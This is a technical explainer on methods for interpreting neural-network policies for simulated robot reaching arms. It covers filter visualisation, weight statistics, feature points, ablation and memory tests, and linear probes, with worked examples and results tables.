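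Kim and Choi's policies are closer to the imitation case, since guided policy search also trains a network to reproduce trajectories. During the reach, they shift from relying on the image to relying on joint position, which could be a sensible use of each input or an early form of the same shortcut. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the related possibility that a policy uses the robot's initial state to select what kind of action to take.

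We do not yet know whether reinforcement learning prevents the shortcut. Lu and colleagues continued training their policies on newly collected experience (last column of the table), and the standard policies with both inputs remained at a disadvantage. But those policies were first trained by imitation, so they may have kept the shortcut from that stage. The Fetch and Jaco policies would allow a cleaner test, because they include groups trained with and without proprioception from the beginning. Swapping one kind of policy for the other for a few steps at different points of a reach would show when, if ever, the joint readings make a policy underuse the camera.

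## What do the convolutional filters respond to?

Attribution methods score the inputs behind a particular movement, but they don't show what the units inside the network have learned to detect. The convolutional layers are a good place to look because each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. If a policy finds its target by colour, some filters should respond to red, and if it uses shape, some should respond to curved outlines.

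A researcher can draw a first-layer filter as a small colour picture of its 8×8 weights for each colour channel. In image classifiers, such pictures revealed filters tuned to particular colours, orientations and spatial frequencies (how finely a pattern repeats). A second-layer filter is harder to draw because its inputs are the maps that the first layer produces. The network of Rusu and colleagues has 16 of these maps, and a stack of 16 weight grids doesn't form a recognisable picture. Activation maximisation instead searches for an image that makes the filter respond.

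### Building an image for a filter

Activation maximisation optimises an artificial image so that a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Training changes a network's weights, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Dai and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Start with a colour image of random noise, with every value between 0 and 1.
2. Resize the image by a random amount, shift it by a random amount and blur it slightly.
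3. Run the network as far as the chosen layer and calculate the filter's average activity, $L$.
4. Calculate the gradient of $L$ with respect to the pixels, scale it to a length of 0.1 and add it to the image.
5. Reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 20 rounds.

If $\tilde{x}$ is the image after step 2, the update is

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\tilde{x} + 0.1\,\frac{\nabla L(\tilde{x})}{\lVert \nabla L(\tilde{x})\rVert_2}\right)$$

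For example, a made-up filter might look at a single pixel and compute $2R - G - B$ from its red, green and blue values. The gradient is $(2, -1, -1)$, with a length of about 2.45, so each round adds 0.082 to red and subtracts 0.041 from green and blue. If the pixel starts as mid-grey, with all three values at 0.5, red reaches its limit of 1 in the seventh round, and green and blue reach 0 in the thirteenth. The result is a pure red pixel, which is the colour this filter responds to most.

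Without the clipping in step 5, the red value in this example would keep rising throughout the search. Scaling the gradient gives every filter the same step size, whether its weights are large or small. Blurring suppresses the very fine, static-like patterns that an unconstrained search tends to produce. Convolutional layers whose filters move several pixels at a time encourage these patterns. The random resizing and shifting remove patterns that work only at one exact size and position. Dai and colleagues tried several such constraints and found that this combination worked best, although some fine patterns remained.

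### Why the image may look like nothing in the scene

The search can produce any image, and only a tiny fraction of possible images look like a robot beside a table. Blurring and shifting make the result smoother but don't make it realistic. Dai and colleagues warn that the search is unlikely to produce an image resembling the training data.

The search also changes the image only slightly. Its 20 steps of 0.1 cover an L2 distance of at most 2, while turning a whole grey 64×64 frame red would require a distance of about 55. With these settings, the image shows the direction in which the response increases rather than the strongest possible response.

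Even an accurate picture of the pattern that activates a filter most strongly leaves out everything else that activates it. The invented filter has a response of 2 to pure red and 1 to pure yellow. Its picture would be red, and would not show that a yellow sphere could activate the filter half as strongly as the target does.

A complementary technique is to collect the patches of real images that activate a filter most. These patches are always realistic, and the top few hundred would show whether a "red" filter also responds to yellow or orange. This would take little computation for a reaching policy, because a full Fetch test produces up to 1,600 frames and a first-layer filter is applied at 225 positions in each, giving at most 360,000 responses to sort. Dai and colleagues recommend the technique but report only the optimised images.

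### The filters of the Fetch and Jaco policies

They made these images for the best of the five seeds in each group. The first-layer filters were mostly edge detectors, which respond where brightness or colour changes abruptly. Image classifiers learn similar filters, and edges are useful for almost any visual task, so this layer reveals little about how a policy reaches.

The second layer differs more between groups. In the Fetch policies trained without domain randomisation, many filters produce images in red, the colour of the target. In the randomised Fetch policies, the images have more structure, with red and blue areas arranged in a particular orientation. This is plausibly because red alone reliably indicates the target when the rest of the scene never changes colour. When the table or the robot can turn red, it may help to detect red next to another colour, as at the edge of the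 target.

The Jaco policies have second-layer filters for colour gradients, whether or not the policies were trained with randomisation. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the Jaco task needs more complex vision than the Fetch task. They also say that some second-layer patterns in the Jaco policies trained with randomisation appear to be detectors of the red target.

The behavioural tests don't show that policies with more structured filters are harder to fool. The non-randomised Jaco policies have more structured second-layer filters than the non-randomised Fetch policies, yet they reached only about a quarter of their targets with a red cube in the scene. The randomised Fetch policies also missed about half of their targets when the cube stood in nine different places. A filter that detects a red edge with blue beside it may respond as readily to a cube as to a sphere, and a 64×64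 image has few pixels to distinguish the two.

It is easier to name what a filter detects when the scene contains many distinct objects. *Understanding RL Vision* studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with coins, enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The paper combined attribution with dimensionality reduction, which summarises many units as a few combined features, and found features that detect particular kinds of object. In the standard reaching scene, a feature that detects the target cannot be distinguished from one that detects anything red.

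### Images for the policy and value outputs

The same procedure works for any unit, including the outputs. Dai and colleagues maximised the output for the largest positive movement in each direction or joint, and also the value estimate. The resulting images had large-scale structure but were mostly impossible to interpret. Images from the non-randomised Fetch policies were mainly red, while those from the randomised policies had a wider range of colours.

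The random shifting in step 2 may be one reason for the poor results. It does no harm to a filter, which applies the same weights everywhere. But the output should respond to the target's position, which is blurred by shifting the image at every step. A large movement to the left may also be the right response to many different scenes, and one image has to represent them all.

The joint readings and the memory state were also set to zero for these images. The joint readings are rarely, if ever, all zero during a reach, so the images show what would activate an output in a situation the policy may never encounter.

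Strong visual inputs activated only two of the actuators, the rotating base and the elbow, which makes sense because these matter most for this reach. One version of the preprint attributes this result to the randomised Jaco policies and another to the Fetch. It must be the Jaco, because the Fetch policies don't control individual joints. The other Jaco joints may depend more on the joint readings or the memory, but this analysis couldn't detect that because both were set to zero.

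### The filter that looked dead

Some first-layer filters in the Jaco policies produced almost black images. In one version of the preprint, Dai and colleagues call such filters "dead", meaning they contribute nothing. This interpretation fitted their other results well, except those for the randomised Jaco policy without proprioception, which relies on the camera alone and so might be expected to need all its filters.

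They then switched off one of the nearly black filters in the randomised Jaco policy with proprioception, and its success rate fell from 81% to 72%. The filter evidently did something useful, although its image didn't show what.

The preprint's cross-reference for these figures is blank, so it's unclear which test they come from. This group reached 99.1% of targets with standard visuals and 89.6% with noisy images, so a starting point of 81% fits the noisy test better. But 81% is also close to what the best randomised Jaco policy without proprioception achieved with standard visuals, so the figures may belong to that policy. If the test used the same 125 targets as the study's other filter removals, the drop is about 11 targets.

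The search procedure may explain why a useful filter looked dead. The network replaces negative responses with zero, so a filter that responds negatively everywhere to the starting noise outputs zero, and a slight change to any pixel leaves that output at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives the search no direction to follow. The same filter could still respond strongly to something in a real camera image. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to start the search from a camera frame instead of noise.

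A blank image is therefore poor evidence that a filter is useless. Deleting such filters to shrink the network could worsen its performance, and someone might not notice if the drop appeared only on noisy images.

### Measuring a filter's weights

Judging filters by eye is slow and subjective, and Dai and colleagues trained forty policies. With the layer sizes used by Rusu and colleagues, each policy would have 48 filters, for a total of 1,920. Dai and colleagues therefore looked for statistics that describe a filter's weights. They examined several across all layers, and most showed no consistent trend. The two most informative were the ℓ1-norm and power spectral entropy.

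The ℓ1-norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values:

$$\lVert W \rVert_1 = \sum_{m,n} |W_{m,n}|$$

Training starts from small random weights, so a large norm means training has strengthened the filter considerably. Engineers who compress networks sometimes use the norm to decide which filters to remove. But it is an unreliable guide to importance, because later layers can cancel it out. Doubling a filter's weights and bias (the constant it adds) while halving the weights applied to its output doubles the filter's norm but doesn't change the network's behaviour.

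Power spectral entropy measures how spatially organised a filter is. The calculation first subtracts the average weight from every weight. It then uses the Fourier transform to express the filter as a sum of wave patterns, where $u$ and $v$ are the vertical and horizontal frequencies of each wave and $M \times N$ is the size of the filter:

$$\hat{W}_{u,v} = \sum_{m,n} e^{-2\pi j\left(\frac{um}{M} + \frac{vn}{N}\right)}\, W_{m,n}$$

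The sum runs over every row $m$ and column $n$ of the filter, counted from 0, and $j$ is the square root of −1. The power of each wave is $|\hat{W}_{u,v}|^2$. Dividing by the total power gives shares $p_{u,v}$ that add up to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly the power is spread among the waves:

$$H = -\sum_{u,v} p_{u,v} \log p_{u,v}$$

Entropy is low for a filter with one clean stripe pattern, which has all its power in a few waves, and high for random weights, which contain a bit of every wave.

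A 2×2 filter is small enough to work out by hand, because the exponential is always either 1 or −1. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Their average is 1.5, and subtracting it leaves 1.5 and −0.5 above 0.5 and −1.5. Three waves remain:

- The horizontal wave is the left column minus the right column, which is $2 - (-2) = 4$.
- The vertical wave is the top row minus the bottom row, which is $1 - (-1) = 2$.
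- The checkerboard wave is one diagonal minus the other, which is $0 - 0 = 0$.

The powers are 16, 4 and 0, so the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The entropy is $-(0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2) \approx 0.50$, using natural logarithms. The table compares this filter with two others.

| Filter | Top row | Bottom row | Horizontal, vertical and checkerboard shares | Entropy | ℓ1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
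| Vertical edge | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tilted edge | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Single spot | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 4 |

The last row shows a weakness that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A filter that picks out one small spot is highly specific, but its power is spread evenly over all the waves, so it gets the highest possible entropy. In an 8×8 filter, a single spot would score higher than typical random weights, whose power is never perfectly even. The measure therefore works for stripes and edges that extend across the filter, but not for small, localised features.

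The entropy measure also misses pure colour detectors. Dai and colleagues measured each two-dimensional grid of weights separately, so a first-layer filter counts as three grids, one per colour channel. A filter that responds to a uniform patch of red has nearly equal weights throughout its red grid. Subtracting the average leaves little except small random differences, which then determine the entropy. The measure would therefore rate a red detector as disorganised, even though red is the most useful cue in this task.

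### Randomised and non-randomised policies compared

Dai and colleagues tested whether domain randomisation changes the filters by pooling the grids from all the randomised policies and comparing them with those from all the others, using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. A statistic of 0.25 means that, for some threshold, the share of grids below it differs by 25 percentage points between the groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups came from the same distribution.

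| Measure | Layer | Change with randomisation | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-norm | 1 | little change | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| ℓ1-norm | 2 | higher | 0.285 | about 0 |
| Spectral entropy | 1 | lower | 0.251 | 5.71 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Spectral entropy | 2 | lower | 0.044 | 3.32 × 10⁻⁹ |

All the policies started with weights from the same distribution, so Dai and colleagues conclude that randomisation produces larger weights and more spatial structure. The two large gaps support this. Randomisation mostly affects structure in the first layer and weight size in the second.

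The p-values make the other two differences look more important than they are. The gap in second-layer entropy is smaller than the gap in first-layer norms, yet its p-value is about four million times smaller because the second layer has more grids. With the layer sizes of Rusu and colleagues, 20 policies have 960 grids in the first layer and 10,240 in the second. In a sample of that size, even a gap of 4 percentage points is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it could still be too small to matter for behaviour.

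The test also assumes that all the grids are independent, but they aren't, because filters in the same network are trained together. Comparing one average per network, with 20 networks in each group, would give larger p-values, though the two large differences might well remain significant.

Structured filters are evidently not necessary for good performance, at least in games. Dai and colleagues report that the Atari agents Such and colleagues compared in 2018 could play well with unstructured filters. Among agents trained with gradients, those with more structured filters tended to perform better, but agents trained with evolutionary algorithms developed no spatial structure even when their scores were competitive.

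Where domain randomisation is too demanding, Dai and colleagues propose rewarding spatial structure in the filters directly during training, in the hope of getting some of the same robustness. This would work only if the structure contributes to the robustness, rather than randomisation producing each separately. Training policies with and without such a reward and comparing them on the same behavioural tests would settle the question, but the study leaves this to future work.

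### Feature points: filter responses as image coordinates

Filter images and entropies describe what a filter responds to in general, but for a reaching policy it is often more useful to know where in the current camera image the filter is responding. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn et al., 2015) presents a network that makes these locations easy to see. The network controls a PR2 robot's arm in tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle and hanging a coat hanger on a rack.

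Classifiers usually discard information about location, but Levine and colleagues wanted to keep it. After the last of three convolutional layers, their network turns each filter's map into a single pair of coordinates, called a feature point. It first applies the softmax function across all positions in the map, and then uses the resulting weights to average the positions. In its simplest form, for a filter $k$ with activity $A_{ij}^k$ at position $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$, this gives

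$$s_{ij}^k = \frac{e^{A_{ij}^k}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{A_{i'j'}^k}}, \qquad (f_x^k, f_y^k) = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^k\,(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$$

The rest of the network receives only these coordinates and the robot's own readings, and outputs the joint torques. Anyone can plot the coordinates as points on the camera image and watch them move during a task. A point that stays on the bottle throughout suggests that its filter tracks the bottle.

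A map with a single row of five positions shows how the averaging works. If the activity is 4 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere, position 1 receives 93% of the weight, and the feature point is at 1.17, slightly closer to the middle than the peak is. If the activity is also 4 at position 5, the two peaks receive equal weight and the point is at 3, where the activity is 0. If the activity is 0 everywhere, the point is also at 3.

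A point on an empty part of the image can therefore mean that the filter responds to something there, to two objects on either side, or to nothing. This ambiguity matters most when there are distractors. A filter that responds to red would put its point halfway between a red target and an equally red cube, and a policy that relied on it would reach between them. Looking at the filter's full map next to the point would distinguish these cases. It might also help explain the points in irrelevant places that Kim and Choi found to have high relevance.

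Feature points also depend on how the network was trained. Levine and colleagues first trained the convolutional layers to predict things missing from the robot's readings, such as object positions. They then trained the whole network end to end, so the filters and their points could adapt to whatever helped the movement. This gave more consistent and more general behaviour than training vision and control separately. But the supervision came from guided policy search, which Kim and Choi also used, so a policy trained by trial and error might place its points differently.

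Feature points are part of the network's design, so unlike activation maximisation, they are not a purely post hoc method. In the network of Levine and colleagues, the later layers receive no visual information except the coordinates of these points. A researcher could apply the same formula to the filter maps of a trained Fetch or Jaco policy and draw the results. The points would then summarise where each filter responds, but the policy would not be using them.

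## Which parts of the network does a successful reach depend on?

Ablation tests whether a policy needs a particular part of its trained network. A researcher disables that part, repeats the behavioural test and counts the missed targets. A picture of what a filter responds to doesn't show whether the policy needs that filter, as the nearly black Jaco filter demonstrated. Dai and colleagues removed single convolutional channels, undid the training of single layers, and stopped the memory state from changing. Two of their results suggest that the memory layer hardly needs training and yet that some policies depend on it, which seems contradictory.

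### Removing one channel at a time

A channel is the map of activity that one convolutional filter produces. Dai and colleagues removed a channel by setting its whole map to zero at every step, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They did this for each channel in both convolutional layers, using the best seed from each of the eight groups. They tested each resulting policy with standard visuals and with pixel noise, on all 80 Fetch targets or on 125 Jaco targets in a single plane. If the layers have 16 and 32 channels, like those of Rusu and colleagues, this comes to 768 tests.

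Removing any one channel barely affected the Fetch policies. The effect on the Jaco policies varied much more, and a few first-layer channels were highly important. The researchers suggest that the Jaco's harder task explains the difference. The Fetch's generous 10 cm tolerance may also hide damage, since a policy that locates the target a few centimetres less accurately can still succeed.

They connect the wider spread in the first layer with the greater variety of its filters. A simpler contributing reason may be that, with the layer sizes above, one channel is a sixteenth of the first layer but only a thirty-second of the second, and every second-layer filter takes input from all the first-layer maps.

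Removing a channel sometimes improved a policy, but only when the intact policy was already missing targets, either because of the noise or, for the randomised Jaco policy without proprioception, because of the standard visuals. (In the preprint's text this is the Fetch policy, but the results table and figure caption indicate the Jaco.) Dai and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of overfitting to the training conditions. However, a policy that already reaches every target can't improve, so gains were only possible where the intact policy missed some. Any change to an imperfect policy may also turn a few misses into hits by luck.

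In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained simpler agents to balance a pole or swing one upright. Removing units also improved some of these agents. They set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer. In the balancing task, removing 30% of the first layer made no difference. They suggest that when a removal does no harm, either the network has spare capacity or other units carry the same information. They also suggest that harmful competition between units might explain the improvements.

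Dai and colleagues expected domain randomisation to make the channels more redundant, so that removing any one of them would matter less, but the results did not support this. In the noisy scene, the randomised policies started with higher scores than the others, but their scores did not vary less from one removal to the next.

### Resetting one layer

The second intervention comes from Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, who studied image classifiers. They saved copies of the network during training. After training, they replaced the weights $\theta_l^T$ of a single layer $l$ with that layer's weights from an earlier time $t$:

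$$\theta_l^T \leftarrow \theta_l^t$$

The experiment reset one layer to its weights from time $t$ in training, left the other layers fully trained, and did not retrain the network. If the network still works, whatever the layer learned after time $t$ was unnecessary. At $t = 0$, the weights are the random values from before training. If the network still works after this reset, the layer's training was not essential, although the layer still does something because signals pass through it.

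In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that only the first layer was very sensitive to being reset to its initial weights. However, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance level. The original random values evidently matter, presumably because the other layers adapted to them during training.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to the best policy in each group. Training ran for up to 5,000 epochs of 4,096 time steps each. Resetting the later layers to their weights from after the first few epochs generally had little effect on performance, even though those weights kept changing during training. In the Fetch policies, resetting the final layer to its initial weights also had little effect. The fully connected layer, which combines vision and proprioception, benefited from training in every group. It took particularly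 long to train in the randomised Jaco policy with proprioception.

Randomised policies were more sensitive to having their weights reset to early and intermediate points in training, which suggests that they kept learning useful things for longer. The randomised Jaco policy without proprioception was the most sensitive and needed training in every layer. Nearly all the other policies worked quite well with the LSTM layer reset to its initial weights, so Dai and colleagues infer that training the recurrent connections was largely unnecessary for these tasks.

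### Holding the memory state constant

The third intervention changes no weights. At each step, the LSTM combines its previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ with new content $g_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $f_t$ (keep), $i_t$ (add) and $o_t$ (pass on) lie between 0 and 1 and, like $g_t$, depend on the current input and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. Dai and colleagues set the hidden and cell states to constant values. These constants must replace $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ rather than the new output $h_t$, because a constant output would make the arm repeat one movement whatever the camera showed. The policy therefore still responds to the current image and joint readings, but no information carries over from earlier steps.

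They fixed each state at its average value from normal test runs. Setting it to zero would be simpler, but would also remove any constant offset that the network may have learned to use. Suppose a memory unit always stays between 0.5 and 0.7, and the next unit multiplies it by 5, so its contribution ranges from 2.5 to 3.5. Fixing the memory unit at its average of 0.6 changes the contribution by at most 0.5, whereas setting it to zero removes at least 2.5. A policy that did not use the variation could fail with the unit at zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed its memory.

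Researchers who study language models have the same concern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states that replacing the value with its average deletes the information that varies and preserves what stays constant. The average is therefore the right comparison for a memory, which is meant to change from one moment to the next.

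The table shows the share of targets reached, averaged over all five seeds. The last column shows the drop in success as a percentage of the normal rate.

| Robot | Randomisation | Proprioception | Normal memory | Constant memory | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1% |
| Fetch | no | yes | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1% |
| Fetch | yes | no | 0.983 | 0.658 | 33% |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.997 | 0.838 | 16% |
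| Jaco | no | no | 0.995 | 0.919 | 8% |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.995 | 0.943 | 5% |
| Jaco | yes | no | 0.650 | 0.422 | 35% |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.991 | 0.746 | 25% |

The non-randomised policies hardly depend on their memory, at least with standard visuals. Holding the memory state at its average reduces their success only slightly, which also shows that doing so is not very disruptive in itself. The randomised policies' success falls far more, and on both robots the drop is larger without proprioception, but they still reach most of the targets they normally would.

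This may be because a single frame is hard to interpret when colours and textures keep changing, so combining several frames helps. That would fit the larger losses without proprioception, when the image has to show the arm as well as the target. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation. Repeating the memory test on their policies whose visuals changed only between episodes would test it.

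Memory also matters to robot policies trained with randomised physics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a physical robot hand managed a median of 13 consecutive rotations of a block with an LSTM policy and 3.5 with a memoryless one. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) tested the role of memory more directly by wiping the LSTM's state partway through simulated trials. The next flip of the cube took much longer, and then the policy sped up again. The researchers conclude that the policy had to relearn how the cube and hand behaved. The physics never varied in the reaching study, so this can't explain why memory mattered there. The two kinds of randomisation probably give a policy different uses for its memory.

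### Why an untrained memory layer can still be useful

The reset test suggests that the LSTM's training hardly matters, while the constant-state test shows that randomised policies need its state to change. Dai and colleagues cite the two results together as an example of using methods to check each other, but don't explain how both can be true.

The likely explanation is that the tests remove different things. Resetting the layer discards its learned weights but lets the state keep changing, and an LSTM with random weights still carries information forward. Dai and colleagues set all biases to zero at the start of training, so an untrained forget gate $f_t$ should be near 0.5. About half of the cell state then survives each step, and about 3% survives five steps, or 0.75 seconds. The hidden state also feeds back into the layer, which can preserve information for longer. The trained layers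 around the LSTM could learn to use these traces. This explanation is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested it on the reaching policies.

There is good evidence that random recurrent networks can serve as memory. Reservoir computing, which began in the early 2000s, relies on this. It keeps a large random recurrent network fixed and trains only the output weights, according to *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025). In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents, including some that learned from images, by freezing the recurrent weights at their random starting values and training the rest. The agents could recall information over hundreds of steps and usually performed about as well as fully trained ones, with modest losses on a few tasks. The paper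 also cites earlier agents with frozen recurrent networks that failed at counting tasks, so a random network is not always enough.

Their agents' recurrent weights were frozen from the start, whereas the reaching policies trained with an LSTM whose weights were changing. The layers around it could have come to depend on those changes, which makes it more surprising that the reset did so little harm. The reset and memory results may also conflict partly because they cover different policies. The reset results describe the best seed in each group, while the memory results average over five seeds that differ considerably, and the best seeds may rely less on memory. Combining the two interventions would help settle this. If a policy with a reset LSTM reaches many fewer targets when the LSTM's state is held constant, the untrained layer must have been carrying useful information.

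Even then, the test would not show what the information is. The state might hold the target's last position or the arm's recent motion, or merely reflect how much time has passed. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested the last possibility on vision-language-action models trained by imitation, whose memory consists of stored camera frames. One task was to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. When the robot paused twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 trials, mostly because it pressed the button too early. Leaving the pause frames out of its memory restored nearly all of the lost success. The policy had apparently used elapsed time to estimate how many repetitions it had completed. Pausing a reaching arm for a few steps, with and without updating the LSTM, would be a similar test.

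### What single removals can miss

Removing one channel at a time can't reveal channels that can substitute for each other. Suppose two channels both detect the target, and each adds 1 to the logit for moving left, while the logit for staying still is 0.5. If one channel is removed, the logit for moving left is still 1 and the arm moves as before. If both are removed, that logit is 0 and the arm stays still. Single removals therefore make each channel look unnecessary, although the reach depends on having at least one of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such effects in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where removing some pairs of units did more damage than the two single removals added together.

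The Fetch policies' tolerance of single removals could therefore reflect redundancy, spare capacity or an easy task. Removing channels in pairs would help distinguish these explanations and is feasible for networks this small. A policy with 48 channels has 1,128 pairs, and testing them all on the 80 Fetch targets would take at most 1.8 million time steps, less than a tenth of a full training run. Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical, as there are 17,296 sets of three. Resetting layers one at a time can also miss their combined importance. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually unimportant layers of a large classifier at once, it performed poorly.

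Setting a channel to zero can also push the network outside its normal range of activity, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input to the next layer rather than the missing information. Dai and colleagues avoided zeros for the memory state but not for the channels. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing a unit at its average harmed its image classifiers more than fixing it at zero, possibly because many units are inactive most of the time, which makes zero a normal value for them. The average can also be a value that never occurs. If a memory unit is at 0.8 for targets on the left and −0.8 for targets on the right, its average of 0 corresponds to neither.

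An alternative is to insert activity recorded in another situation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, calls this probably the most principled option because every inserted value occurs naturally. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applied a version of it to vision-language-action models. The researchers took activity from a run in which the robot had to reach for one object and inserted it into a run with a different target. In one model, replacing the activity in just one of the 36 connections between the vision-language part and the part that generates movements shifted the planned path more than halfway towards the first object.

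They then checked this result by training new versions of the model. A version that kept only the influential connection and the one on either side of it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original model to use a single connection, it succeeded in 44.5% of trials with the influential connection but only 17.8% with one from an earlier layer. Researchers could test a reaching policy in a similar way by training it from scratch without the channels or layers that seem unnecessary and seeing whether it still learns to reach.

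## What information can be read from the hidden layers, and does the policy use it?

A linear probe tests what information a layer carries, whereas an ablation can show only that the policy needs the layer. The probe is a linear model fitted to predict a known quantity, such as the target's position, from the layer's activity. If its predictions are accurate in new situations, the layer contains that quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though the policy may not use it.

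### Fitting a probe

Let $h_n$ be the list of activations in a layer at frame $n$, and $p_n$ the target's true position in centimetres. The probe predicts $\hat{p}_n = W h_n + b$, and ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \lVert p_n - W h_n - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights. Suppose a single unit has activities of −1, 0 and 1 when the target is at −10, 0 and 10 cm. The best weight is $20/(2+\lambda)$, which is 10 without a penalty and 8 with $\lambda = 0.5$. The penalty makes the fit slightly worse on the recorded frames but usually better on new ones.

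*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used plain linear regression, with no penalty on the probe's weights. A penalty matters more for a reaching policy because there may be little data. With the layer sizes of Rusu and colleagues, the second convolutional layer has 1,152 outputs, while a full Fetch test produces at most 1,600 frames and only 80 different target positions. A probe without a penalty has enough weights to come close to memorising the target positions.

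Dai and colleagues did not fit linear probes, but their simulated arms would suit the method:

1. Run the policy on many targets and record every layer's activity, along with the true positions of the target and gripper.
2. Set aside some target positions with all their frames. (Splitting the frames at random would put nearly identical images of the same target on both sides.)
3. Fit a separate probe for each layer and each quantity, and choose $\lambda$ using only the remaining targets.
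4. Predict the positions for the targets set aside and report the error in centimetres.

Many studies instead report $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe accounts for. A probe that always guesses the middle of the target region has an $R^2$ of 0 on either robot, but its root-mean-square error is about 10.8 cm on the Fetch and 20 cm on the Jaco, whose targets are more spread out. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would mean errors half as large, about 5.4 cm on the Fetch and 10 cm on the Jaco.

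A successful reach also creates a misleading correlation. The gripper finishes within 10 cm of the target, so in late frames a probe could predict the target's position fairly well from activity that encodes only the gripper's position. Placing the arm and the target independently of each other removes this correlation. But the LSTM's state then matches no real history, so the early frames of normal runs are better for that layer.

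### Comparisons that give the error a meaning

A low error shows an effect of training only if it is lower than a probe could achieve without the trained network. One such baseline is a probe on the raw pixels. In the standard scene, if the target adds the same amount of red wherever it stands, its position can be roughly read by multiplying each pixel's redness by its horizontal coordinate and summing the results, because this sum rises steadily as the target moves right. A probe on a hidden layer could therefore do well because the input was already easy to read. In randomised scenes, changes in the background would swamp this sum, so those scenes are a better test of the effect of training.

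Another comparison is with a probe on a network that has the same architecture but random weights. This control can give a clear result for large models. Ahmed and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained copy of the part of one model that generates movement did no better than chance. The result would probably be less clear for a reaching network, because two random convolutional layers still preserve a coarse map of the image. If the probe's error is 3 cm on the trained layer and 4 cm on the untrained one, training has added little to the information the probe can read.

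A probe for the gripper's position needs a separate comparison with the joint readings. In a policy with proprioception, these readings enter at the fully connected layer, so a probe there may simply convert joint angles into a position. The convolutional layers receive only the image, so tests for visual self-localisation should use those layers.

### Overlap between test scenes

Dai and colleagues measured how much a layer's activity changed across the test scenes, such as those with a distractor, pixel noise or dimmer light. This method doesn't require choosing a quantity to predict.

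They first projected the activity into two dimensions using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the activity varies most. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points close together, often at the expense of the overall layout. UMAP is similar to t-SNE but preserves more of that layout.

To measure the overlap, they applied the soft nearest neighbour loss to the t-SNE projection. If $x_n$ is a projected point, $y_n$ is its test scene and $B$ is the number of points, the score is

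$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left(\log \sum_{b \neq n} e^{-\lVert x_n - x_b\rVert^2/T} \;-\; \log \sum_{\substack{a \neq n \\ y_a = y_n}} e^{-\lVert x_n - x_a\rVert^2/T}\right)$$

Each exponential measures how near another point is, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly this measure falls with distance. The first sum covers all other points, and the second only those from the same scene. If all of a point's near neighbours come from its own scene, the two sums are nearly equal and the point contributes almost 0. If points from other scenes make up half of the first sum, the point contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. A higher score therefore means more overlap between scenes, which Dai and colleagues call entanglement.

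| Robot | Randomisation | Proprioception | First convolutional | Second convolutional | Fully connected | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Jaco | no | no | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
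| Jaco | yes | no | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.37 |

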